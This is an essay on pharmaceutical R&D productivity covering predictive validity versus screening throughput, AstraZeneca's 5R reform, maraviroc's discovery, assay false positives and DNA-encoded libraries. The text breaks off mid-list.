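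Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the cost per drug at $1.19 billion in 2010. The cost has therefore risen 2.2-fold in 15 years. American consumer prices rose by nearly half over the same period, so the real increase is about 50%. Deloitte's sample contains only very large companies and has grown from 12 to 20, whereas the approvals count covers all companies, so this increase doesn't necessarily conflict with a flat number of approvals per dollar. Smaller companies now start about two-thirds of Phase I programmes. Even a 50% increase is a clear slowdown, since the real cost would have tripled on the old trend.

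AI has yet to change these totals. Deloitte finds that companies have not achieved the promised savings in time and cost at scale. IQVIA reports a more encouraging early result for small companies, whose AI-enabled programmes had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years. That was higher than the rate for similar companies' other programmes, but failure rates are highest in Phase II.

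## Why a more accurate test can beat a larger screen

Screening could have made new drugs much cheaper only by sending better candidates into human trials, and trial success rates give little sign that it did. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat drug research as a series of decisions, each based on an imperfect test, and calculate how the results depend on the number of candidates tested and the accuracy of the test. A small difference in accuracy often matters more than a very large difference in the number of candidates.

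### Scores, true values and thresholds

Each candidate in the model has a test score, Y, and a true value, R. The score might be how tightly a compound binds to a protein, while the true value is how well the compound would eventually do with patients and regulators. Across all candidates, both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them, ρ (rho), is the test's predictive validity. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks the candidates in exactly the right order, and one with a ρ of 0 is no better than picking at random.

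Predictive validity is different from repeatability. An enzyme assay can have an excellent Z′ factor and still have a ρ close to 0. Repeating such an assay reduces random error but can't make it predictive.

A candidate is good if its true value is above one threshold, and it passes the test if its score is above another. The score threshold also represents throughput. If it is 2.32, one candidate in 100 passes, so a company has to test about 100 to find one that does. If it is 3.09, only one in 1,000 passes. In the model, the only effect of testing more candidates is that a company can set a higher score threshold and still find some that pass.

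Three rates describe how well the test sorts candidates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that pass.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad candidates that pass.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of passing candidates that are good.

### Good and bad candidates at each stage

Every stage of research multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by the same kind of factor:

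good/bad after the stage = good/bad before the stage × TPR/FPR

Suppose a library has 100,000 compounds, of which 100 are good, and a first screen with a ρ of 0.5 passes the top 1,000. In the model, about 23 of those are good. The TPR is 23% and the FPR just under 1%, so the ratio of good to bad compounds improves from 1:999 to about 1:42. Suppose an animal test then passes 60% of the remaining good compounds and 6% of the bad ones, which multiplies the ratio by ten. This leaves about 14 good and 59 bad compounds, a PPV of 19%. Together, the two stages reject 86 of the 100 good compounds, most of them in the first screen.

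A stage that passes good and bad candidates at the same rate reduces their number without raising the proportion of good ones. If the first screen had a ρ of 0, its top 1,000 would contain about one good compound, the same as a random 1,000 from the library. With a ρ of 0.6, they would contain about 35.

### The best of N candidates

The effect of ρ is easiest to see when a company tests N candidates and keeps only the top scorer. In the model, a candidate's true value is

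R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E stands for everything that affects the true value but not the score. E averages 0 whatever the score, so a candidate's expected true value is ρ times its score. The expected true value of the winner is therefore ρ times the expected highest score among N draws from a bell curve. That highest score is 3.85 for 10,000 candidates and 4.86 for a million.

| Candidates tested | Expected top score | True value, ρ = 0.3 | True value, ρ = 0.5 | True value, ρ = 0.6 | True value, ρ = 0.9 |
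|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 3.47 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 1.32 | 2.19 | 2.63 | 3.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 4.38 |

With 10,000 candidates, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the winner's expected true value from 1.93 to 2.31. To reach 2.31 with a ρ of 0.5, the company would need a top score of 4.62, which takes about 300,000 candidates, 30 times as many. Testing a thousand candidates with a ρ of 0.9 works as well as testing a million with a ρ of 0.6 or about 200 million with a ρ of 0.5.

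Screening more candidates adds so little because scores follow a bell curve, and very high scores quickly become rare. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds 0.61 to the top score, and the next two tenfold increases add 0.53 and 0.48. The winner's true value rises by only the fraction ρ of each gain. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million therefore adds 0.91 to the winner's true value if ρ is 0.9, but only 0.30 if ρ is 0.3.

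The probability argument behind the screening boom is correct that a large enough library almost certainly contains a compound that works. But it assumes that any good compound in the library will be found, as if the test were perfectly accurate (ρ = 1).

The comparison so far ignores price, and a more accurate test may cost much more per compound. In the example, a company testing 10,000 compounds should be willing to pay up to about 30 times as much per compound to raise ρ from 0.5 to 0.6. At Armstrong's 1999 price of about a dollar a well, that is about $30, enough for a better cell assay but not for a test in animals.

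### Accuracy against throughput

Scannell and Bosley ran the model with ρ between 0 and 0.98 and throughput of up to ten million candidates. They assumed that one candidate in 100 was good in one version, and one in 100,000 in another. Over much of this range, changing ρ by 0.1 affected the PPV more than changing throughput tenfold. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a tenfold change in throughput large, but a 0.1 change in ρ too small to distinguish from experimental noise.

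Higher throughput helps when ρ is high, especially if good candidates are very rare, but when ρ is very low, even several tenfold increases achieve almost nothing. Scannell told Lubroth that quality beats quantity but "the best thing is quality plus quantity".

Companies use several tests in a row, so Scannell and Bosley also compared sequences of tests. In these runs, a tenth of the candidates were good, and they set each test's threshold at the level that a tenth of all candidates would reach.

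| Tests in the chain | ρ of each test | Candidates screened per good one found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.3 | about 739 |

With perfect tests, every entry in the last column would be 10. One test at 0.9 beats three at 0.6 because each extra test also rejects some good candidates. Extra tests do make the survivors more likely to be good, and four tests at 0.9 give a PPV of 91%. Four tests at 0.3 give only 48%, even after screening more than 30 times as many candidates.

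A second test can even make the result worse if it agrees closely with the first but has little to do with the true value. Greasy compounds, for example, stick to many proteins, so a second assay on an isolated protein will tend to pass the same ones as the first. A compound that does very well in both is likely to be greasy. Tests that go wrong for different reasons, a pattern Scannell calls "uncorrelated wrongness", are much more useful together. He says this reasoning persuaded him to help found Etheros, a company working on brain diseases, whose compounds had done well in 12 studies of very different injuries in macaques, rats, mice and pigs. None of those results comes from patients, so they aren't yet evidence that the reasoning works.

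### Domagk's mice and the hepatitis C replicon

*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, looks for real cases of the same effect. One is Prontosil, an early antibacterial drug that Gerhard Domagk found in 1932 after testing probably no more than several hundred dyes in mice infected with streptococcus. Prontosil protected the mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish. The body has to convert it into its active form, so an enzyme screen, or even a screen on live bacteria, would have missed it.

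Sixty years later, the industry's enzyme screens drew on about ten million compounds in total and produced no comparable drug. The follow-up shows that the model predicts this result if Domagk's test had a ρ of 0.8 and the later screens had a ρ of 0.2. The top-scoring compound of 200 then has an expected true value of 2.20, compared with 1.06 for the top-scoring compound of ten million. If one compound in 1,000 is good enough to be a drug, Domagk's top scorer has about a 9% chance of being one, and the larger screen's has about a 2% chance.

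Nobody measured either correlation, so the numbers only show that the explanation could work. Domagk also had an easier task, because Prontosil acts on a narrow range of bacteria and the later companies wanted drugs that kill many kinds. The follow-up paper argues, however, that the industry found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s using tests similar to Domagk's.

In the search for hepatitis C drugs, accuracy and throughput worked together. Researchers isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. About ten years later, Lohmann's group made replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells but can't form new viruses. Some also carry the gene for a firefly enzyme, which makes the cells containing them glow. A replicon is less like a real infection than a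 whole virus is, but it includes the copying machinery that the drugs needed to block, and it gives a strong, steady signal, so companies could screen on a large scale. Drugs from all the first classes that attack the virus directly, including sofosbuvir, went through replicon tests during development, and combinations of them now cure the disease quickly.

### Disease models that retire themselves

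A gradual fall in ρ could have cancelled the gains from cheaper tests. In the best-of-N example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.53 cancels the gain from testing 100,000 candidates instead of 10,000. Scannell and Bosley think a fall of this kind caused much of Eroom's law.

Good disease models may fall out of use because they succeed. A disease model is a stand-in for the disease, such as an infected mouse or a dish of tumour cells. An accurate one leads researchers to drugs that work, the drugs become cheap generics, and companies lose interest in the disease. The stomach-acid tests that led to cimetidine and omeprazole are an example, since hardly anyone now needs a better ulcer drug. An inaccurate model leads to no cure, so the disease remains a good market and researchers keep using the model because they have nothing better. Over time, the models still in use would get worse on average, even if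 no single model changed.

Cancer research fits this description quite well. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute routinely tested compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. These cells grow fast, as do some blood cancers, which double in size every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more to double. The tests found drugs that cure childhood leukaemia and a few other fast-growing cancers but do little for most patients with advanced tumours. Even so, fast-growing cells remained the standard test for decades. The same test can therefore have a high ρ for one cancer and a low ρ for another.

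Success rates by type of drug also fit this argument, but they can't separate an accurate test from an easy disease. Shih and colleagues studied around 10,000 drugs, and the 2022 follow-up lists some of the extremes. Drugs that block the stomach's acid pump succeeded every time against duodenal ulcers, while one class of brain drugs failed every time against stroke. The same difference would appear if ulcers were simply easier to treat than strokes.

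The hypothesis also fits antibiotics poorly. Tests in infected mice had not been retired when companies moved to isolated enzymes in the 1990s. Companies chose a test with a lower ρ because it was faster and seemed more scientific, and Scannell and Bosley list choosing tests this way as a separate cause. They point out that managers can count compounds and costs and report them to their superiors, while the predictive validity of a new test is "an educated guess at best".

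The argument also partly supports the view that earlier researchers picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell had criticised that explanation because its proponents never said what the fruit was. In this version, the fruit is the diseases with accurate models, which have been running out.

### Compounds that don't follow a bell curve

The calculations depend on normal distributions, in which extreme candidates are very rare. Scannell and Bosley repeated theirs with other distributions and report that the results were sometimes identical, often similar and sometimes different in predictable ways.

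Large screens would be worth much more than the table suggests if a few compounds were so much better than the rest that testing ten times as many candidates doubled the value of the best one, instead of adding half a standard deviation. Drug sales are distributed somewhat like this, with a few blockbusters earning a large share of the revenue.

Extreme errors have the opposite effect. If the highest scores come from false signals, such as those from compounds that interfere with the light in the aequorin assay, enlarging the library mainly adds more false signals and makes the top of the list worse. A single correlation for the whole library can't show this, because a test may separate poor compounds from average ones very well and still be useless among the top few.

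Even with perfect bell curves, a test is less informative among candidates it has already selected. If ρ is 0.6 across a whole library, the correlation among the top 1% of scorers is only about 0.23, because their scores are so similar. The same test is therefore a poor way to choose among its own hits.

### Estimating ρ before the trials

To measure ρ directly, researchers would have to give patients a representative sample of candidates, including those that failed the test. This would be unsafe and too expensive. Researchers have trial results only for compounds that passed.

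They would also need a lot of compounds. According to the 2022 follow-up, telling a ρ of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence takes sample sizes in the hundreds. Telling 0.5 from 0.6 takes about 760 candidates for each test, if the two tests use separate sets and the researchers accept a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. Scannell and Bosley estimate that there are about 1,000 approved drug molecules in the world. So researchers usually can't detect the difference that is worth a thirtyfold increase in screening.

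If no one can measure ρ beforehand, a low ρ can explain any failure afterwards, which is a serious weakness of the theory as an account of history. Scannell and Bosley themselves criticize the low-hanging-fruit explanation for the same kind of circularity. The follow-up paper acknowledges the problem and compares predictive validity to dark matter, which explains a good deal but "largely defeats direct measurement".

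Toxicity is one area where researchers have paired results from animals and people. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the IQ Consortium, a group of drug companies. Animal tests predicted 48% of the toxic effects that later appeared in people, and gave a false alarm in 16% of cases where no such effect appeared. A warning in animals therefore triples the odds of toxicity in people, which is useful but far from decisive. These figures exclude compounds that the companies dropped because of their animal results, so the rates for all candidates could be better or worse.

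When no measurement is available, the follow-up recommends judging a test by a checklist. Researchers should ask whether the model reproduces the biology of the disease, whether its doses, timing and measurements resemble those of a clinical trial, whether the experiments are well run, and for which patients the results should hold. By 2007, at least 883 drugs had shown some benefit in animals with strokes and 97 had gone into human trials, but only two, aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug, clearly worked in people. One of the failures was tirilazad, and the checklist might have caught a mismatch in its timing. The typical delay between the stroke and the first dose was ten minutes in 19 animal studies and five hours in the human trials.

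The check is quick by the industry's standards. For Alzheimer's disease, the follow-up estimates that an expert would need several weeks to set up the criteria, then a week or two for each rodent model. Yet a review of 28 information packs for drugs entering Phase I found that fewer than a third contained anything to justify the choice of animal model.

### What a better test is worth

The follow-up also estimates the dollar value of accuracy, treating all the work before Phase I as one large test. Raising that test's ρ from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each candidate that enters trials, when finding such a candidate costs about $100 million. A rise of 0.1 is worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug launched. These values depend on the same bell curves and on assumed profits. Scannell owned a consultancy whose clients included companies selling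 disease models, so he had an interest in the result.

Mellnik and Scannell (2025) argue in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* that companies don't see this value in their accounts. The standard way to value a drug in development multiplies the expected reward by the chance of passing each stage and subtracts the expected costs. Suppose two Phase II trials cost the same and drugs have the same chance of passing them, but one uses a noisy measure of symptoms and the other a reliable sign of the disease process. Success in the second trial is much stronger evidence that a drug works, yet the standard formula gives both drugs the same value because it includes the chance that a drug will pass but not whether the drugs that pass are good. The formula also treats the stages as independent, but Scannell told Lubroth that there would be no point in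 running Phase II if its results had nothing to do with Phase III.

Mellnik and Scannell's replacement includes a trial's reported result, what that result would be without random error, and the drug's real worth. In their example, the drug has a 39% chance of passing whatever ρ is. A passing drug's chance of being profitable increases by 18% when ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but by only 1.5% when ρ rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

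The apparent conflict with the 2016 paper, where greater accuracy keeps helping at high levels of ρ, comes from how strict each test is. A test that passes 39% of candidates can raise the share of good ones at most about 2.6 times, even if it is perfect, while a screen that passes one in 10,000 can raise it far more. The 18% increase is also relative, taking the chance of profit only from roughly 2.8% to 3.3%. Accuracy matters most in the early stages, where companies discard nearly every candidate.

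Even a company that understands this may prefer to invest in compounds. It can patent a molecule, but competitors also benefit if it develops a better disease model. Cancer researchers told Scannell that they knew their models were poor, but that rivals could copy the target as soon as early trial results came out, without having paid for the model. Scientists also rarely tell managers that their model is bad, because the managers might cancel the project.

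### AstraZeneca's reform

AstraZeneca came closest to testing these ideas in practice. Between 2005 and 2010 it took more compounds into late-stage development than the average company, but they failed more often, according to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018). BioPharma Dive reports that 2% of its projects reached the market, against 6% for the industry, and that its success rate in Phase III was 60%, against 67%. Safety problems were the main reason for more than half of the failures. The company's scientists concluded that management targets for the quantity of research had sometimes done harm. Scannell and Bosley quote this finding in support of their model.

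In 2011 AstraZeneca began to judge projects by five questions, known as the 5R framework. They asked whether the target was right for the disease, whether the drug reached the right tissue, whether it was safe enough, which patients should receive it, and whether it would sell. Teams had to explain how acting on the target would help, and managers encouraged them to look for measurable signs that a drug was working and for the patients most likely to respond. By 2014 the early portfolio was significantly smaller than three years before, according to Bio-IT World's *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (2014), though the company said it was too early to see tangible benefits.

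In January 2018 AstraZeneca reported that 19% of the candidates from its main research unit got through Phase III in 2012 to 2016, compared with 4% in 2005 to 2010. The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) notes that this was an in-house report.

In the model, an improvement this large requires a large rise in ρ. If one compound in 1,000 is good and a company passes one in 10,000, ρ has to rise from about 0.37 to 0.60 for the PPV to rise from 4% to 19%. But the same improvement could come from an unchanged test if the proportion of good compounds in the starting pool were about 5.6 times as high. Much of AstraZeneca's reform concerned the choice of targets, which changes the pool. A company that drops doubtful targets before screening may get better candidates from the same assays. One can also treat the choice of target as a test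 with its own ρ, but the success rates can't show which part of the process improved.

Mene Pangalos, who took charge of AstraZeneca's research unit in 2010, also carried out a "root and branch reform" and cut spending, according to Scrip's *AstraZeneca's Pangalos On How He Turned Around R&D Productivity*. Pammolli and colleagues found that failure rates in early trials were falling across the industry at the time. AstraZeneca had also started from an unusually bad period, with results so far below average that they would probably have improved somewhat without any reform.

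The dates are another reason for doubt. A drug needs about seven and a half years to get from candidate to the end of Phase III, according to timings published by Steven Paul and colleagues, so few candidates chosen under the new rules could have got that far by 2016. The 19% presumably combines the pass rates of different projects at different stages, including late-stage drugs that the company had chosen under the old system.

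Researchers were still arguing about these figures in 2026. Groenen, a critic of Filipova's work on failure rates, had proposed that the predictive validity of the whole chain of decisions explains persistent failure better than animal testing does. Filipova and colleagues replied that AstraZeneca's results don't isolate the effect of any one change, because the company had changed its targets, dose modelling, choice of patients and safety tests together, and had also brought in human tissue models. Both sides accept that better decisions probably helped.

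In 2018, BioCentury raised a different objection, that AstraZeneca's figures came from well-established targets and conventional types of drug, where researchers can check their tests against past successes and failures. It thought a more telling test of the framework would be whether it could speed up work on new biology, where researchers have no such record.

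## Drugs that began with a high-throughput screen

A screen with a poor test can still lead to a good drug if chemists replace the test soon enough. Pfizer's HIV drug maraviroc began with a screen of about a million compounds, and those the chemists chose to work on had no detectable effect on the virus. Yet the project went from idea to launch in ten years, faster than any other at Pfizer's laboratories in Sandwich, England, according to The Scientist's *Coreceptor Kapow*.

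### Maraviroc

HIV enters certain immune cells by attaching to two receptors. A protein on the virus's surface, gp120, first attaches to CD4, which changes gp120's shape so that it can attach to the second receptor, usually CCR5. The virus then fuses with the cell. In 1996 several groups reported that some people who had been exposed to the virus repeatedly without becoming infected had no working CCR5. Van Der Ryst (2015) explains in *Maraviroc* that both copies of their CCR5 gene were missing the same 32 letters. Tony Wood, who led the chemistry at Pfizer, called the mutation "a knockout experiment done by nature", and few drug targets have such direct evidence from people.

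The chemists had no obvious molecule to modify, because CCR5 naturally binds proteins. James Black had been able to start from histamine, which is a small molecule. A screen was a way to find any small molecule that bound to CCR5.

The ideal assay would have shown whether a compound stopped gp120 from binding to CCR5. Nobody had one, and Manos Perros, who led the biology, thought developing it would take another year or more. The team instead took human cells carrying CCR5, added a radioactive version of MIP-1β, a molecule that naturally binds to the receptor, and looked for compounds that blocked this binding. They didn't know whether gp120 bound to the same part of the receptor, and a laboratory in Brussels later showed that it doesn't. They hoped a compound would lock CCR5 into a shape that gp120 couldn't bind to.

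The screen gave dozens of hits. The chemists dropped most of them using the rule of five and similar filters, and discarded another group as possibly toxic. That left four series, two of which led to maraviroc. The starting compounds were too greasy and bound too weakly. They also blocked cytochrome P450, the liver enzymes that break down many drugs. This is dangerous for HIV patients, who take several drugs at once.

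The team needed nine months to work out why its compounds had no effect on the virus. The compounds all bound in the same pocket deep inside CCR5, but the resulting change in the receptor's shape didn't stop gp120 from binding. Adding an amide group changed the shape enough for the compounds to work. Perros's group also built an assay that came much closer to real infection, using two lines of cells, one with CD4 and CCR5 on its surface and the other with the viral proteins. One line contained a gene that produces a signal, and the other contained the switch for that gene, so the signal appeared only when cells from the two lines fused.

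The researchers used a cheap assay to screen a million compounds, although it predicted antiviral activity poorly. They needed the better assay only for the compounds that the chemists made afterwards.

The best compound was close to selection for trials when the team found that it blocked hERG, the heart channel. Schering-Plough had withdrawn a CCR5 drug from trials because of the same problem. The chemists spent the last 18 months of their work solving it. More polar compounds blocked hERG less, but the gut absorbed them poorly, and when the chemists improved absorption, the liver removed the compounds too quickly.

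From these failures, the chemists eventually learned how greasy a compound could be and still last in the body. They then went back to a triazole, a compound with a different ring, which they had discarded because it didn't stop the virus. They made it active against the virus with changes they had learned from other compounds, and added two fluorine atoms to slow its breakdown. Black's team had also found its lead by going back to a compound that had failed an earlier test.

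*New insights into protein–protein interaction modulators in drug discovery and therapeutic advance* reports that an earlier compound blocked 99% of the hERG channel's activity at 1 micromolar, while a triazole blocked 30% at 0.3 micromolar. If both follow a simple binding curve, the triazole was roughly 70 times less potent at blocking hERG.

| Step | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer forms a project team | Late 1996 | |
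| Chemistry | Two and a half years | 965 compounds made, one chosen |
| First trials in healthy volunteers | October 2001 | |
| First results in patients | 2003 | Virus in the blood fell about 40-fold at the highest dose |
| Phase III | 24- and 48-week results | Patients on maraviroc were about twice as likely to reach undetectable levels as those on placebo |
| US approval | 2007 | |

The team made 965 compounds in two and a half years, or about seven a week. A handful of chemists could have matched that at the pre-1980s rate of one to three compounds a week each. The screen had tested about a thousand times as many compounds, but the chemists couldn't learn about the amide group or the hERG problem from its results.

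Maraviroc works only against HIV that uses CCR5, so doctors have to test for this first. It also failed to match efavirenz, an older drug, in a trial of previously untreated patients, although *HIV-1 Entry, Inhibitors, and Resistance* reports a later approval for first-line treatment. Many companies looked for CCR5 blockers, but most of these projects failed, even with an excellent target and a large library. *CCR5 as a Therapeutic Target in HIV Disease* describes maraviroc as still the only small-molecule CCR5 blocker approved by the FDA.

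### The case for screening

Sorafenib also began with a target-based screen, and gepotidacin with a screen for antibacterial activity. In a 2011 defence of high-throughput screening (HTS), Ricardo Macarron and colleagues cited discoveries including sitagliptin, a diabetes drug, eltrombopag, which raises platelet counts, and the work that led to daclatasvir, a hepatitis C drug. Daclatasvir's discoverers tested compounds on replicons and found a way to stop the virus without first choosing a target. Macarron and his colleagues dismissed the charges that screening had caused the industry's decline and stifled creativity as myths, and argued that chemists need it to find new kinds of molecule.

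David Horrobin, a British researcher, made one of the best-known attacks on high-throughput screening (HTS) and combinatorial chemistry. Dunlap, in *Critics of high-throughput screening ask*, reports Horrobin's estimates of how many compounds chemists made for each marketed drug. The figure was about 100 when Black and three other Nobel laureates were at their most successful, 10,000 to 30,000 for most of the industry between 1960 and 1990, and well over a million after combinatorial chemistry and HTS arrived. Horrobin questioned whether making more compounds was the best way to find more drugs.

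The figures are less damning than they look. A hundredfold rise in compounds per drug doesn't have to raise the cost of a drug if a chemist can make hundreds of times as many compounds a year, as Scannell's group estimated. A company also uses the same library against many targets, but Pfizer made only 965 compounds specifically for maraviroc. The figure of 100 for the earlier period also seems low, since Black's team had made about 200 compounds before it found one that blocked histamine in the stomach.

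Defenders also said the critics were judging too early. In 2008 the screening specialist James Inglese predicted that within a decade people would be asking which new drugs had been found without high-throughput methods. Slides from Pfizer's Sandwich laboratories, published by SCI, a British society for the chemical industry, quote his forecast. David Burns, who ran screening at Abbott Laboratories, was more modest, telling McGee that screening had become a better integrated part of drug discovery but was "not the panacea".

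### False hits

Most compounds that score well in a screen are false positives. Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *Hit Identification* quotes an editorial in a chemistry journal warning that 80% to 100% of initial hits can be artefacts if a laboratory doesn't run the right controls.

Some compounds absorb or give off light at the wavelength that the assay measures. Others react chemically with almost any protein, and many form tiny particles in water that trap the enzyme and stop it from working. In 2010 Jonathan Baell and Georgina Holloway described groups of structures that repeatedly interfere with assays in these ways, and named them pan-assay interference compounds, or PAINS. Chemists can now search a library for these structures by computer. According to the editorial, no protein-reactive PAINS hit from a target-based screen has ever led to a drug.

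The filters can't settle the matter alone, because a flagged compound may still bind to the target properly. Chemists therefore run further tests:

- They repeat the assay with a different target. A compound that scores there too is probably interfering.
- They measure the same effect by a different physical method, for example one that doesn't use light.
- They add a mild chemical that neutralises some reactive compounds, and see whether the activity survives.
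- They test close relatives of the hit. If it really binds, small changes in structure should alter its potency in a way that makes sense.

The second assay should give false hits for different reasons from the first. Suppose a library of 500,000 compounds contains 50 that act on the target and another 2,500 that give a false signal. Only 2% of the hits are real. A second assay that passes 80% of the real hits and 1% of the false ones leaves 40 real and 25 false. If both assays depend on light, and the second passes half of the false hits, it leaves 40 real and 1,250 false, so 97% of the remaining hits are false.

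Even a real hit is usually far from the final drug. Boström and Brown, in *Where Do Recent Small Molecule Clinical Development Candidates Come From?*, compared the starting compounds of recent projects with the molecules that went into trials. More than half of the final molecules were structurally very different from their starting compounds, and the average weight gain was 85 daltons. A hit of 415 daltons would therefore typically reach the rule of five's limit of 500. This is another reason the heavy products of early combinatorial chemistry were poor starting points. Cambridge MedChem Consulting gives a stricter "rule of three" for starting compounds, which requires a weight below 300 daltons and a logP of no more than 3.

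### The dispute over first-in-class drugs

In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined the 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008 to see whether the industry had been running the wrong kind of screen. They found that 75 were first-in-class, meaning they worked in a way no earlier drug had, and that 50 of these were small molecules. Phenotypic work had produced 28 of the 50 and target-based work only 17, although companies had concentrated on targets for years. The difference was largest among drugs for the brain and nervous system, where seven were phenotypic and one was target-based, according to extracts from their paper in the University of Trieste's *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?*.

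Swinney and Anthony argue that binding to a target is rarely enough to make a drug work. How the drug changes the target's shape and how long it stays attached can matter as much, and a simple binding assay doesn't measure either. Maraviroc illustrates their argument, although it came from target-based work. The first compounds bound to CCR5 without stopping HIV, and Perros's group found that all the compounds that worked stayed attached for a long time. Each time a compound comes off, the virus has another chance to bind.

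Target-based work did much better among the 164 drugs that followed an existing mechanism, producing 83 of them, while phenotypic work produced 30. A simple explanation is predictive validity. Once one drug has shown that blocking a target helps patients, a test on that target is a much better guide to which other drugs will work.

In 2014 Jörg Eder and two colleagues at Novartis extended the earlier study's period by five years and got the opposite result. They attributed 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based work and 33 to work without a target.

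| First-in-class drugs | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without a target | 28 | 32 |
| Biologics | 25 | 34 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 113 |

The results differ partly because Eder's team counted nearly all biologics as target-based, while Swinney and Anthony kept them separate. If biologics are left out of the Eder count, target-based drugs still lead, but by 45 to 32 instead of 78 to 33.

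Eder's team also defined phenotypic screening much more narrowly, as testing a large number of compounds, mostly chosen at random, without a target in mind. Most of the drugs that Swinney and Anthony had called phenotypic began with a compound whose effects people already knew. Varenicline, for example, which helps smokers quit, came from cytisine, a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine. Under the narrower definition, only eight of the 113 drugs came from phenotypic screening, and one of those was an antibody. Of Swinney and Anthony's 28, only sirolimus and daptomycin still count as phenotypic. Five others, including the antibiotic linezolid, are missing from the later list of first-in-class drugs.

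A typical drug in the later study took 22 years from the first publication of its target, mechanism or type of molecule to approval. All but four of the drugs found without a target originated before 1985, when target-based methods were only starting to spread. Approvals in 1999 are therefore weak evidence of how well companies were choosing their methods that year. Swinney and Anthony considered such a delay and saw little sign of it, but their data covered only ten years, a short time in which to detect a delay of about 20 years. The later study, which covered a longer period, found many more target-based drugs in its last five years, although its yearly figures show no statistically significant trend.

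The count by Eder and colleagues at Novartis is more useful for judging target-based research as a whole, but neither total measures the success of large screens. Of the 45 target-based small molecules, 18 began with HTS, 18 with known compounds, six with rational design and three with other kinds of screening. Eder and colleagues defended target-based work but thought that the "brute force" approach of the late 1990s had hampered creativity and productivity.

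### Where drugs and candidates start

HTS has a similar share in other surveys. *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* (Tomé, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which 19 of 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 with a known starting compound came from HTS. It also cites a success rate of about 50% for HTS in drug discovery. That is far higher than at GSK, where 7% of antibacterial screens gave a lead. Boström and Brown examined 66 clinical candidates described in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* in 2016 and 2017 (the dates are from Buvailo's summary of their work).

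| Group | Number | From HTS | From known compounds | From other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs approved 1991–2008 with a known starting compound | 58 | 33% | not given | not given |
| First-in-class small molecules approved 1999–2013 | 79 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| Clinical candidates published 2016–2017 | 66 | 29% | 43% | 28% |

The other sources of the 66 candidates included smaller screens of compounds chosen for the target, design from the target's three-dimensional structure, and libraries of very small molecules called fragments. Fragment libraries usually hold a few thousand compounds at most, but they have led to eight approved drugs, according to *Fragment-to-Lead Medicinal Chemistry Publications in 2024* (2025). Chemists at Roche and Genentech used a similar mix of sources between 2009 and 2020, as *Small-Molecule Lead-Finding Trends across the Roche and Genentech Research Organizations*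 describes.

Brown later extended the survey to 156 candidates published between 2018 and 2021. Known compounds were again popular starting points, and Cambridge MedChem Consulting notes that few of the candidates seem to have come from phenotypic screens. A team may start from a known drug to remove a side effect, or to overcome resistance caused by a mutation in the target. The surveys could understate what screening has contributed, because a known compound may itself have come from another company's screen. They could also overstate it, because a company that found its lead in a screen might have found another one without screening.

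The shares still put a rough limit on the direct benefit. If none of the 19 drugs from HTS would have existed without it, screening raised the total from 39 to 58, or by about half. Under the same assumption, the 29% share among clinical candidates implies an increase of about 40%. Either would be a valuable contribution, but screening's promoters had expected far more than a 50% gain, and output per dollar fell about 4.7-fold between 1990 and 2010.

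The argument that critics judged screening too early has also weakened. Drugs from the screens of the 2000s have been reaching the market for years, and output per dollar has still not clearly recovered. Screening now supplies perhaps a quarter to a third of the starting points for new small-molecule drugs. Yearly approvals hardly rose while screening was becoming routine, so it probably replaced older sources of leads, or made up for their decline, more than it added to them.

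## Billion-compound libraries and automated cell imaging

The screens of the 1990s and 2000s gave every compound its own well, which limits even a large company to about two million compounds, according to *vScreenML v2.0*, a paper on computer screening. Three newer approaches repeat the bet of the 1990s on a larger scale. Two get around the limit, as chemists can mix billions of compounds in one tube, each attached to a DNA label, or use a computer to test molecules that nobody has made yet. In the third, the American company Recursion kept the wells but used microscopes and AI to get far more information from each one.

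### A billion compounds in one tube

Sydney Brenner and Richard Lerner proposed DNA-encoded libraries in 1992. Chemists make them by split-and-pool synthesis, but attach each molecule to a short strand of DNA instead of a plastic bead. When they add a building block to a portion, they also add a piece of DNA that identifies the block, and an enzyme joins this piece to the strand. After three rounds, each molecule carries a barcode listing its three blocks in order. With 1,000 blocks per round, 3,000 portions are enough to make a billion compounds.

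Doing without beads saves a lot of space. A billion beads 0.2 millimetres across would fill about six litres, whereas a million DNA-tagged copies of each of a billion compounds weigh less than a milligram.

The whole library goes through the test together:

1. Attach the target protein to magnetic particles and add them to the library.
2. Pull the particles out with a magnet and wash off everything that hasn't stuck to the protein.
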